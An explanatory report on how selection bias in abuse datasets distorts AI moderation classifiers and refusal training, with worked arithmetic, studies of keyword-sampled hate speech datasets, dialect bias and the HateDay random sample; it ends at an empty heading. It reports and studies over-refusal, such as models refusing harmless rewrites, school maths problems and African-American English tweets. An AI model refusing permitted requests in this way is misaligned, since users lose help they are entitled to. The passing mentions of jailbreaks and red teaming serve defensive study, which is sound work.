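# Selection Bias in the Abuse Data Used to Train AI Safety Behaviour

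## How records of abuse become refusals, and how selection distorts them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude normally refuse harmful requests, such as those for a phishing email or a recipe for a nerve agent, and a separate filter may stop the exchange before any answer appears. Developers train this behaviour partly on abuse data, which consists of records of harmful content or harmful requests that developers and researchers collect to train or test safety behaviour. A record might be a racist post copied from a social network, or a conversation in which a user tried to get malware written.

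Every method of collecting records of abuse misses some cases and finds some kinds more easily than others. This causes selection bias, a systematic difference between the cases collected and the cases that exist. A model trained on such records may comply with harmful requests of a kind the records hardly cover (harmful compliance), or refuse harmless requests that resemble the abuse the collectors happened to find (over-refusal).

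It is hard to establish how much of this happens in commercial systems, because companies keep the make-up of their safety data secret. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, covers all the private datasets the company obtained from data suppliers in one general sentence about "a diverse set of domains and contexts". It gives no breakdown of safety data by language or source. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, notes that developers often do not disclose the details of their adversarial tests either. The evidence therefore comes from companies' general descriptions of their practice, experiments on models that anyone can download, and arithmetic.

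### Where the records come from

Academic researchers often search social networks for slurs and other keywords, then pay people to label the results. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, reviewed 63 public datasets for training abuse detectors and found Twitter posts in 39 of them. English was the most common language, with 25 datasets, and there were none in Russian or Farsi.

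AI companies can also draw on their users' traffic, reports and ratings. Some investigators infiltrate closed groups, often under an assumed identity, and record what members do there. Security firms sell threat intelligence, which is information about malicious actors and their methods. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, pays outside vendors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of attacks on its models. Hired testers and outside experts do red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

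### Three routes from a record to a refusal

Developers use these records to train a moderation classifier, to train the chatbot itself, and to build tests that reveal failures, which they then fix. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes all three uses at that company.

A moderation classifier is a separate model that scores text for harm. People label a set of texts as harmful or harmless, training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels, and the developer picks a score above which the system blocks a text or sends it for review. Anthropic runs several such classifiers at once, some of them specially trained versions of Claude, each watching for a particular kind of violation. Part of their training material can come from the company's own traffic. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training*, the company may use consumer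 conversations that its systems have flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. So the flags that exist today help to decide what tomorrow's classifier sees. (Some developers go further and let the current model's scores choose which examples people label next, a method called active learning.)

Refusal training works on the chatbot directly. The developer takes a model that already answers questions and continues its training on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually with some harmless requests and helpful answers mixed in. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training minimises as

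$$L = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request and $y_r$ is the refusal paired with it, while $x_b$ is a benign request and $y_a$ is a helpful answer. The loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the model gives the desired reply a lower probability. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count relative to the helpful answers. Abuse that nobody collected appears in neither sum, so how the model responds to it depends entirely on how well training on the collected cases generalizes.

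Developers use red-team records to repair a model's refusals. When testers find a prompt that gets past the refusals (a jailbreak), the developer changes the model or its filters until the prompt fails. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, describes reproducing, mitigating and retesting each reported jailbreak. Sometimes the attacks themselves become training examples. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes training an older Llama model from Meta further on attack prompts generated by a program. The model then resisted attacks better, including some unlike those in its training. Experts can also provide warning signs rather than individual prompts. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year attacking Claude, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons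 from ordinary ones about energy or medicine. Anthropic used the list to build defences.

One comparison suggests that the choice of records matters a good deal. In *TRIDENT* (2025), researchers trained the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each of seven datasets of harmful prompts and had people judge its answers to standard sets of test prompts. On the XSTest set, the model failed 32% of the time before this training, 33% after training on HH-RLHF, and 7% after training on WildBreak, the best result of the seven. On another set, HarmBench, WildBreak had the worst result of the seven, with a failure rate of 10%. A dataset that does best against one sample of attacks can therefore do worst against another. The datasets differ in more than whose abuse they contain, so selection cannot explain the whole spread, and a gap of a few points on one test may mean little.

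### Inclusion probability

The size of the distortion follows from a short calculation. Call the full set of cases that a dataset is meant to stand for its target population, and let $p_g$ be the share of that population that belongs to group $g$. A group can be a language, a platform, a type of fraud, or anything else that affects collection. Let $s_g$ be the group's inclusion probability, the chance that a given case of abuse from that group ends up in the dataset. Out of $N$ cases in the world, $Np_g$ belong to the group, and collection keeps about $Np_g s_g$ of them. Divide by everything collected, and $N$ cancels:

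$$q_g = \frac{p_g s_g}{\sum_h p_h s_h}$$

Here $q_g$ is the group's share of the dataset, and the sum runs over all groups $h$. Selection bias between groups means that $q_g$ differs from $p_g$.

Suppose people make 1,000 abusive requests in each of two languages, and collection catches 10% of them in one language and 1% in the other. The dataset then holds 100 records in the first language and 10 in the second, a 91-to-9 split, even though the abuse was evenly divided. The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A collector who caught 1% in both languages would have a small dataset with the right proportions. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because doubling the original rates would double the number of records but leave the split unchanged.

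If the rates are known, a standard correction from survey statistics is to count each record $1/s$ times. Each record in the first language then counts as 10 cases and each in the second as 100, so both totals return to 1,000. This correction is enough if the only goal is to estimate how much abuse there is in each language.

A model needs examples of what the abuse looks like, though, and weighting doesn't add any. If one scheme makes up 5% of the abuse in each language, the chance that a hundred random records all miss it is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Ten random records miss it 60% of the time, and counting each of them a hundred times doesn't add the missing scheme. The weights also make the data less informative than the number of records suggests. By the usual rule of thumb (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of their squares), these 110 weighted records are about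 as informative as 36 records drawn at random from both languages together. All of this assumes that the ten are a random sample of the abuse in their own language. If they are the ten crudest attempts, the ones that a weak filter could spot, the sample is also biased within that language, and the weights don't correct for it.

Where $s = 0$, there is no record to weight, so no correction is possible. This can happen even with a uniform sample, which is about as even-handed a method as a company could choose. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study at OpenAI. The sample excluded users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, as well as temporary chats, corporate accounts, conversations with file attachments, and everything that came through the API, the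 interface other companies' software uses to call the model. An attacker who works only through the API therefore has an inclusion probability of zero in that sample. The researchers say their estimates best describe the conversations they kept.

Anthropic's rules for consumer data have a similar gap, but here an abuser can help create it. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets users choose whether their chats may be used to improve models and the detection of scams and abuse, and it does not apply to business or API customers. Flagged conversations can be used for safety work whatever the user chose. Someone who opts out, sends no feedback and evades the existing detectors therefore seems to contribute nothing to the next round of training, at least by this route. Threat intelligence may catch some of these people, but the company does not say how many.

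Collectors seldom know $s$ for any group. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that most researchers who sample by keyword do not know how common their keywords are. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the number of missing cases from the overlap between two incomplete lists (capture-recapture), but for most abuse data the weights in the correction above are guesses.

### How the same arithmetic produces over-refusal

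The problems described so far come from abuse that is missing from the data. Harmless text is missing too, usually in far larger amounts, because nobody sets out to collect it.

Suppose people use a word 10,000 times, 200 of them abusively and 9,800 harmlessly. If data collection aimed at abuse keeps half of the abusive uses (100) and 1% of the harmless ones (98), about 51% of the collected uses are abusive, compared with 2% of all uses. A classifier trained on this data that had only this word to go on, and that blocked anything more likely harmful than not, would block all 10,000 uses, even if every label in the dataset were correct.

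Experiments by Xue and colleagues suggest that real models often fail to look past the word, even though they have the rest of the sentence to go on. The researchers took harmful requests from a refusal-training set and had GPT-4o remove the harm while keeping the rest of the wording. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". Before refusal training, a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. After training on refusals alone ($\alpha = 1$), it refused all of them. With most of the weight on helpful answers ($\alpha = 0.2$), it still refused 71%. In that second setup, it refused 45% of looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details, so refusals become less frequent as the wording moves away from the collected abuse.

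Harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones had an inclusion probability $s$ close to zero. The data included the burglar's request but not that of the office manager who lost the key. The harmless half of the training mix came from Alpaca, a general set of about 22,000 instructions, mostly on unrelated subjects. When Xue and colleagues replaced it with just 248 harmless requests built from the wording of the harmful ones, refusals on a set of everyday user questions fell from 57% to 21%, and refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. Successful attacks on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8%, though the figure had been 86% before any refusal training. The models were small, and their makers or people who later modified them had already removed most of their caution, so the exact percentages should not be applied to a commercial chatbot, but the direction of the effect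 is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

Single words can also trigger refusals, even in a newer model. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one word at a time to the end of harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, almost never refused. They had ranked words by their effect on the model, and those at the top, mostly sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crime, raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. The model usually treated the added word as part of the request, which makes some of those refusals understandable. The experiment cannot show where the sensitivity came from, because nobody outside Alibaba knows what abuse data the model was trained on, but a dataset like the one in the example above would be enough to produce it.

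A developer can avoid the problem by writing the examples instead of collecting them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a moderation classifier trained on generated text. For each kind of harm, its makers specified what to block and what to let through, such as journalism or support for victims. They then generated harmful and harmless examples on the same topics and in the same vocabulary, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat a word as a sign of harm by itself. This does less for abuse the makers never thought of, because a specification can only cover what its writers know about, and selection has shaped their knowledge too. OpenAI's training summary mentions generating data for languages and domains where real data is scarce, and lists safety among the purposes such data may serve, but gives no quantities.

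### Two things that are not selection bias

Wrong labels can produce symptoms very similar to those of selection bias. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, attribute selection bias to unrepresentative observations and label bias to annotations that are wrong in a way that depends on who is speaking. Their standard example of selection bias is software for analysing grammar that was trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and works best on text by middle-aged white men, who wrote most of the articles. For label bias, they cite evidence that people who label hate speech make more mistakes on posts by Black authors. *How to be fair?* (2024) makes the same distinction formally, treating label bias as a change to only the label in a record.

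Label bias differs from selection bias in that perfect annotators would remove it, but they would not change any record's probability of being included in the dataset. Labelling is still a sizeable problem. In their survey of the field, *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) report that one group of researchers questioned 10–15% of the labels in two widely used datasets, and that definitions of hate speech differ so much between research teams that some datasets are incompatible. A dataset can have both faults. If a filter trained on bad labels is used to choose which messages people review next, the labelling error becomes a selection error in the following round.

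Deliberately oversampling abuse does no harm if the collector records the sampling rates. It is also sensible, because abuse is rare and a collector who sampled posts purely at random would spend nearly all of the labelling budget on harmless ones. Vidgen and Derczynski put the prevalence of abuse, the share of all content that is harmful, at probably under 1% on most platforms, whereas the datasets they reviewed were 36.7% abusive on average. In the example of the 10,000 uses, a collector who kept a random half of the abusive uses and a random 1% of the others could count each abusive record twice and each harmless one a hundred times. This gives 200 abusive uses and 9,800 harmless ones, which recovers the true rate of 2%. Without the sampling rates, the same 198 records would not be enough to work out that figure.

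### What the data should represent

All of these calculations need a target population, and the right choice is not obvious. Shah and colleagues stress that the same data can be biased for one application and sound for another. Abuse data has at least three plausible target populations, with conflicting implications.

All traffic is the natural target when setting a classifier's threshold, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how common abuse is. If a classifier catches 90% of abuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, 98% of its flags are correct on a test set that is 36.7% abusive, but fewer than half are correct on a platform where 1% of messages are abusive. Williams and colleagues found a comparable advantage for representative data in forecasting. They took real conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the violations. For types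 of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these counts predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions from prompts that OpenAI had picked because earlier models handled them badly were right in 7 of 13, hardly better than guessing. The gap is wide, though 13 cases is a small sample.

However, a random sample of all traffic is nearly useless for teaching refusals, because abuse is so rare in it. OpenAI forecast from such a sample that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. At that rate, finding 100 examples would mean reading more than a million replies, and harassment is much more common than help with a biological weapon. Refusal training needs abuse attempts, with enough examples of each language and tactic for the model to learn from, plus the harmless requests that most resemble them.

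Even a perfect sample of attempts would consist mostly of petty ones. If 990 attempts in 1,000 are insults and 10 are serious efforts to build a weapon, weapons make up 1% of attempts. If each attempt is weighted by the damage it could do, with a weapon counting as a thousand insults, weapons make up 91% of the weighted total. Developers appear to think in roughly these terms when they commission a year of nuclear red teaming. Williams and colleagues, despite their success with ordinary traffic, still call stress tests crucial for rare and severe harms. But someone has to choose the weights, and no sample can establish that a weapon should count as a thousand insults and not a million. A company that ranks harms by their danger to the public in its home country may give very little weight to a scam that ruins people in a country where it has no staff.

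The three purposes need more than one dataset. Vidgen and Derczynski advise deciding what a dataset is for before building it, and OpenAI's recent reports partly follow this advice. The GPT-5.6 report gives forecasts from a uniform sample alongside scores on deliberately hard cases, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the hard cases are "not representative of average production traffic". Neither report says which abuse attempts the hard cases are supposed to represent.

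## Hate speech datasets built by keyword search

Between 2016 and 2018, three academic teams published datasets of labelled English tweets that other researchers used for years to train and test hate speech classifiers. The teams described how they had found the tweets, which AI companies rarely do for their safety data, so outsiders could trace errors in the classifiers back to the searches. Those classifiers were simple by today's standards, so their error rates can't be assumed to apply to current systems.

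### Three searches

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and other terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. They noted which words kept appearing in hateful tweets and settled on 17 search terms. These included insults such as "feminazi", ordinary words such as "immigrant", and "MKR", short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television cooking contest whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. In two months the search collected 136,052 tweets. They labelled 16,914 of these, judging 3,383 sexist, 1,972 racist and 11,559 neither.

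They left the three groups unbalanced to keep the data realistic, but the search terms had already set the proportions. About 32% of the labelled tweets were sexist or racist, whereas Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, put abuse at between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets, depending on the type. Searching for an ordinary word such as "immigrant" does have the advantage of also finding some of the harmless tweets on the same subject that a classifier needs.

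The keyword search also filled the dataset with tweets about a few subjects, written by a few people. The cooking contest's hashtag was the third most common term in the sexist tweets, and a contestant's name, "Kat", was fifth. Waseem and Hovy acknowledged that viewers of the show had written many of these tweets. All the racist tweets came from nine accounts. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) recounted and found that one account had written 99% of the racist tweets and two had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. The search was almost certain to pick up the one prolific racist account, but the chance of inclusion was close to zero for nearly everyone else who posted racist tweets in those two months.

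*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) took its search terms from Hatebase, a website where internet users collect terms they consider hateful. The team searched Twitter for these terms, found 33,458 users who had written them, and downloaded those users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all. They then randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. In a sample like this, if one term is a hundred times as common as another, it supplies about a hundred times as many tweets, even if people rarely mean harm by it.

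At least three paid online workers labelled each tweet, and the majority called only 5% hate speech, 76% offensive but not hateful, and 17% neither. Some tweets were neither because Hatebase also lists words such as "bird" and "charlie". A hateful tweet that contained no listed word could not enter the dataset. The classifier also had trouble with tweets in the dataset that expressed hatred without the usual slurs. It classified as harmless a tweet saying that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had the right to be alive in the United States. It missed almost 40% of the hate speech, and the team recommended looking for training data that is hateful without particular keywords.

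Founta and colleagues came closest to a random sample. Over eleven days in spring 2017, they collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream, which then carried 1% of its traffic, and discarded spam, retweets and non-English tweets. They had 80,000 tweets labelled, of which about 70,000 were drawn at random. The other 10,000 were a "boosted" sample of tweets that software had rated strongly negative in mood and that contained at least one word from two lists of offensive terms. When the team compared equally large sets of random and boosted tweets, nearly all the abuse was in the boosted set. The whole collection therefore contains a fairly ordinary range of harmless tweets, but much of its abuse is angry swearing. A calm, politely worded attack on an ethnic group could be included only through the random sample, where abuse of any kind was scarce.

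### Why good test scores did not transfer

Researchers usually test a classifier by training it on part of a dataset and checking its predictions on the rest. Wiegand and colleagues tested the same simple classifier this way on six abuse datasets, after merging each dataset's categories into "abusive" and "not abusive". They calculated an F1 score for each class and averaged the two. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the classifier finds most members of a class and raises few false alarms. A coin flip would average 50 at best.

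A classifier scored 80.5 on Waseem and Hovy's dataset. This was suspiciously high because more than half of the dataset's abusive tweets contained no word from a large lexicon of abusive terms, and such abuse, which works through stereotypes or sarcasm, is hard to detect. Scores were only about 70 and 72 on two other datasets that had a lot of this kind of abuse and were also collected by topic.

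To find out what the classifier had to go on, Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in each dataset by how strongly they pointed to abuse. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, can be written as

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, \text{abuse}) = \log \frac{P(\text{abuse} \mid w)}{P(\text{abuse})}$$

where $P(\text{abuse})$ is the share of all tweets in the dataset that are abusive, and $P(\text{abuse} \mid w)$ is the share among tweets containing the word $w$. A word unrelated to abuse scores zero, and a word that occurs only in abusive tweets gets the highest possible score. In the dataset from Founta and colleagues, the top ten consisted almost entirely of swear words, slurs and insults. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".

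Many of the sexist tweets were complaints about women commentating on football. Harmless football talk was missing because none of the 17 search terms would have matched it, so the word "football" was a reliable sign of sexism in this dataset. The sampling inflated the word's association with sexism, as in the earlier example of a word that people use 10,000 times, mostly harmlessly. The cooking contest is absent from the top ten although its hashtag was common, presumably because "MKR" was itself a search term and also brought in plenty of harmless tweets about the show.

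The team then collected 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport and ran the trained classifier on them. It flagged 70% as abusive. The researchers read all 500 and found that at most 5% were abusive, so at least 325 of the roughly 350 flags were wrong.

An ordinary test doesn't reveal these problems, because the test tweets come from the same search as the training tweets, and "football" is just as good a clue in both. If one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, a random split puts some of its tweets in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can score well by recognising one person's style and favourite subjects. Two research teams had reported improvements from giving their classifiers information about each tweet's author, but they had tested this only on this dataset.

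When Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 topic words unrelated to abuse, the classifier's F1 score fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. The search terms also helped predict the labels, because "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones.

The drop was much larger when the classifier was tested on a different dataset. A classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored between 53 and 62 on the other five datasets. One trained on the tweets from Founta and colleagues scored 84.7 on Wikipedia comments, close to the 88.2 of a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. The Founta and Wikipedia datasets both began with a random sample and then added more abuse. A classifier trained on the results of a topical search learns shortcuts that work only on those results.

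The six datasets in this comparison came from different websites, so the differences between them could be due to the websites and not to the sampling. Razo and Kübler (2020) addressed this in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* by drawing both kinds of sample from the same source, 20,000 comments at a time. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with random sampling and 52.0 with sampling based on a list of contentious topics. On comments from another platform, Civil Comments, the figures were 33.7 and 28.9. Repeated random samples differed from each other by only two or three points, so topic sampling did make abuse harder to detect, but the choice of website made a bigger difference than the choice of sampling method. A narrower search was not always worse, since Civil Comments samples that mentioned "Trump" gave an F1 of 38.9, higher than the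 broad list of topics.

These results weaken any ranking of sampling methods based on the six datasets. They don't affect the football test, which involved one dataset and one platform. Razo and Kübler also tested each classifier on comments sampled the same way as its training data, so their experiment did not measure transfer. Even a test on another team's dataset uses tweets that somebody selected, so it cannot replace a test on a random sample of all posts.

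### Tweets in African-American English

Selection can also affect how a classifier treats a group of speakers. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, examined this for African-American English, a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. The researchers trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. Three are described above. The fourth contained tweets from Waseem and Hovy's search that feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled, and the fifth contained harassing tweets that another team had gathered using ten keywords and phrases.

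They ran the classifiers on a separate collection of tweets. A statistical model had estimated each user's dialect from word use and from census data on the places people tweeted from, which gave 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. From each group they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets and averaged the share of tweets that each classifier assigned to each label.

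| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Same search, activists' labels | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Harassment dataset | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
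| Founta and colleagues | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data labelled only 0.1% of black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets as racist. The researchers suspected this was because the racist tweets in its training data were mostly anti-Muslim, and only a handful contained the n-word.

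Part of the gap in the table comes from vocabulary. One spelling of the n-word, which many African Americans use casually, appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. When the researchers looked only at tweets containing it, most of the gaps narrowed and a few reversed. The classifier trained on the 2017 Hatebase tweets labelled 58% of these black-aligned tweets as hate speech, against 65% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets with a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the data from Founta and colleagues labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones as hate speech, a wider gap than among all tweets. Nobody had checked which tweets were actually abusive, so some of the difference in the table may be genuine.

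Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, could count errors because they also tested classifiers on human-labelled tweets held out from training. A classifier trained on the Hatebase tweets wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. With the data from Founta and colleagues, the rates of false "abusive" labels were 26% and 4.5% respectively. The team also used tweets from survey participants who had stated their race, which avoids guessing it from language. The Hatebase classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. This gap is smaller than the one between dialects, as expected if the classifier reacts to dialect and many African Americans don't tweet in African-American English.

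### How much is sampling and how much is labelling

A tweet in African-American English could enter the 2017 Hatebase dataset only if it included a listed word, and some listed words are everyday vocabulary in that dialect. Davidson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the search had over-represented the dialect for this reason. Annotators labelled most of the collected tweets "offensive". Sap and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between that label and the estimated probability that a tweet was in African-American English. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat harmless features of the dialect, such as its spellings, as signs of offence, because the search excluded every tweet that had those features but no listed word.

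Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on labelling in which online workers judged 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the text, while others were also shown the tweet's probable dialect or told to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text judged that tweets in African-American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% for workers shown the dialect and 30.1% for those told to consider race. All three groups judged the same sample of tweets, so selection cannot explain the difference.

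Neither team separated the effect of sampling from the effect of labelling, and the published numbers aren't enough to do so. The experiment measured only how much a hint changes workers' judgments. The full labelling error could be larger than this change, because workers who get the hint may still misread a dialect they don't speak. It could also be smaller, because some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues note.

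The effects of the two causes also multiply. Suppose a fair search would have collected 100 harmless tweets in the dialect, and careful annotators would have wrongly labelled 10 of them offensive. Doubling either the number of tweets collected or the annotators' error rate produces 20 wrong labels, and doubling both produces 40. Of the 30 extra errors, sampling alone accounts for 10, labelling alone for 10, and the combination for the other 10.

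The other datasets give hints of both biased labelling and an effect of the search. The disparity remained with the activists' labels, which Davidson and colleagues took as a sign that activists may share the biases of other annotators. But the activists were labelling tweets from the same 17-term search, so the search may have caused the disparity instead. The dataset from Founta and colleagues was mostly a random sample, and its disparity was still among the largest. This points towards labelling, especially since 48% of the annotators were in Venezuela and may not have known American dialects well. However, much of the abuse in this dataset came from its boosted tweets, which all had to contain an offensive word.

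The problem extended beyond academic classifiers. Sap and colleagues tested Perspective, a publicly available toxicity-scoring tool from Google's parent company. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African-American English, at 95%.

### The wider collection of datasets

Three of the 63 datasets in Vidgen and Derczynski's review dominated the field: Waseem and Hovy's, the 2017 Hatebase tweets and a set of Wikipedia comments. The share of abuse in the 63 ranged from 1% to 100%, and two datasets whose creator had not searched specifically for abuse were at the bottom of that range. The reviewers also noticed that researchers had sampled far-right communities more than far-left ones, so a classifier might learn a right-wing way of talking along with the hatred. For 27 of the datasets, the creators gave no information about who had labelled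 them.

Some of the datasets kept changing after publication. Waseem and Hovy released tweet identification numbers instead of the tweets, so anyone who wanted the text had to download it from Twitter. By 2020 many of the tweets were gone. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that abusive tweets disappear faster than harmless ones, and that the most blatant abuse probably disappears first. Later users therefore get only the tweets left after two rounds of selection, one by the original search and one by Twitter's moderators.

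*From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages, and Waseem and Hovy's tweets were still among them. It is not known whether any of the early tweets are still used in the safety filters of commercial chatbots. Among public datasets in the eight languages, English's share fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% by 2023, while Arabic rose to second place with 12 datasets.

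A count by language hides large differences between countries, however. Tonneau and colleagues used location tags and the places people named in their profiles to work out where the Twitter users in the datasets lived. Compared with their share of the world's English speakers, users from the United States and the United Kingdom were heavily over-represented, and those from India, Nigeria and Pakistan were under-represented. The exact proportions are uncertain because the team could locate only 8% of the posts in the English datasets, and people in some countries may be more willing than others to state where they live. Part of the imbalance comes from Twitter, whose users are not spread evenly across the English-speaking world.

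In Arabic and Spanish, the imbalance was often deliberate. Jordan led the Arabic data because the largest dataset was built to study users there, and Chile was prominent in Spanish because one team had searched for Chilean expressions. Creators of English datasets almost never mentioned a country, and none stated both where their tweets came from and where their annotators lived. Location matters for labelling as well as coverage, because a word can be an insult in one country and not in another. "Paki" is a racial slur in Britain and a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan. A classifier that learned the word from British tweets is likely to flag Pakistanis who use it about themselves, and it may never have seen the insults used against the Fulani, an ethnic group often targeted by online hatred in Nigeria.

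## HateDay: a random sample of one day on Twitter

Testing on randomly chosen posts avoids the shortcuts that made the early classifiers look good, but it is expensive because hate is so rare. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran such a test for eight languages. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from an archive of all the public tweets of 21 September 2022, about 375 million including retweets. The sample had 20,000 tweets in each of Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, plus 20,000 from each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, where "offensive" meant abusive but not aimed at an identity group.

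Within each sample, a tweet's chance of being included did not depend on its wording. The archive's creators had also saved each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted, so Twitter's moderators had little time to remove it first.

### How much hate, and against whom

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. India had the highest prevalence, at 1.7%, and Kenya had one of the lowest, at 0.2%.

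These figures depend heavily on the definition of hate. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team had annotators apply Twitter's own rules to 30,000 random tweets per language and country from the same archive. HateDay had counted attacks on political groups as hate, but Twitter's rules did not protect such groups. Average prevalence fell to 0.29%. In Kenya it stayed at 0.2%, while in India it fell to 0.56%, which suggests that around two thirds of the hate in HateDay's Indian sample was political. Some of the fall may come from other differences in the labelling.

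Under Twitter's rules, the most common targets were groups defined by race, ethnicity or national origin, followed by gender, but the specific groups varied by place. Violent tweets that were still online five months later included threats against Tutsi people, Palestinians and a Greek user whom the writer promised to attack if Greece and Turkey went to war. Frequent targets in Nigeria include northerners, the Igbo and Fulani herdsmen (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024, *NaijaHate*).

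### Why rare hate lowers the scores

The team ran publicly available classifiers on HateDay and measured their average precision, a score from 0 to 100% for how well a classifier ranks hateful tweets above the others. To calculate it, sort the tweets from the highest hate score to the lowest and go down the list. At each hateful tweet, note what share of the tweets so far are hateful, then average these shares:

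$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

Here $H$ is the number of hateful tweets and $r_k$ is the position of the $k$-th one in the ranking. If there are two hateful tweets, in second and tenth place, the shares of hateful tweets up to those positions are 1/2 and 2/10, and average precision is their mean, 35%. A random ranking has an average precision of about the prevalence of hateful tweets, which is 0.7% in HateDay.

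Mean average precision was 9.4% on HateDay, 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on functional tests. Functional tests are short sentences written to check one ability at a time, such as telling a slur from a harmless word that resembles it. The 9.4% is far better than chance, but at that level harmless tweets usually outnumber hateful ones even near the top of the ranked list.

Selection bias is only one possible reason for the drop from 40% to 9.4%. The rarity of abuse lowers average precision by itself, because a smaller share of a classifier's flags are correct. If a classifier flags half of the hateful tweets and 1% of the others, 96% of its flags would be correct in a dataset that is 31% hateful, the figure *NaijaHate* gives for existing English datasets. At HateDay's prevalence, only 26% would be correct.

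The harmless tweets in a random sample are also easier to recognise, which raises classifiers' scores. The Nigerian study illustrates both effects, because Tonneau and colleagues tested the same classifiers on several kinds of sample. One classifier adapted to Nigerian tweets scored 83% on held-out tweets from its own training collection, where just over a quarter of the tweets were hateful. It scored 34% on 30,000 random Nigerian tweets, of which 0.16% were hateful. If the values it gave to hateful and harmless tweets had followed two bell curves of equal width, the rarity of hateful tweets alone would have cut the 83% to about 8%. The classifier probably did better than that because most random tweets are small talk that it could easily rank low, whereas a search for hateful words also finds harmless tweets that contain them.

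The gap between 40% and 9.4% therefore doesn't measure the selection bias. Isolating the bias would require removing hateful posts from the academic datasets until they were as rare as in HateDay, and the harmless posts would still differ from HateDay's.

### European and non-European languages

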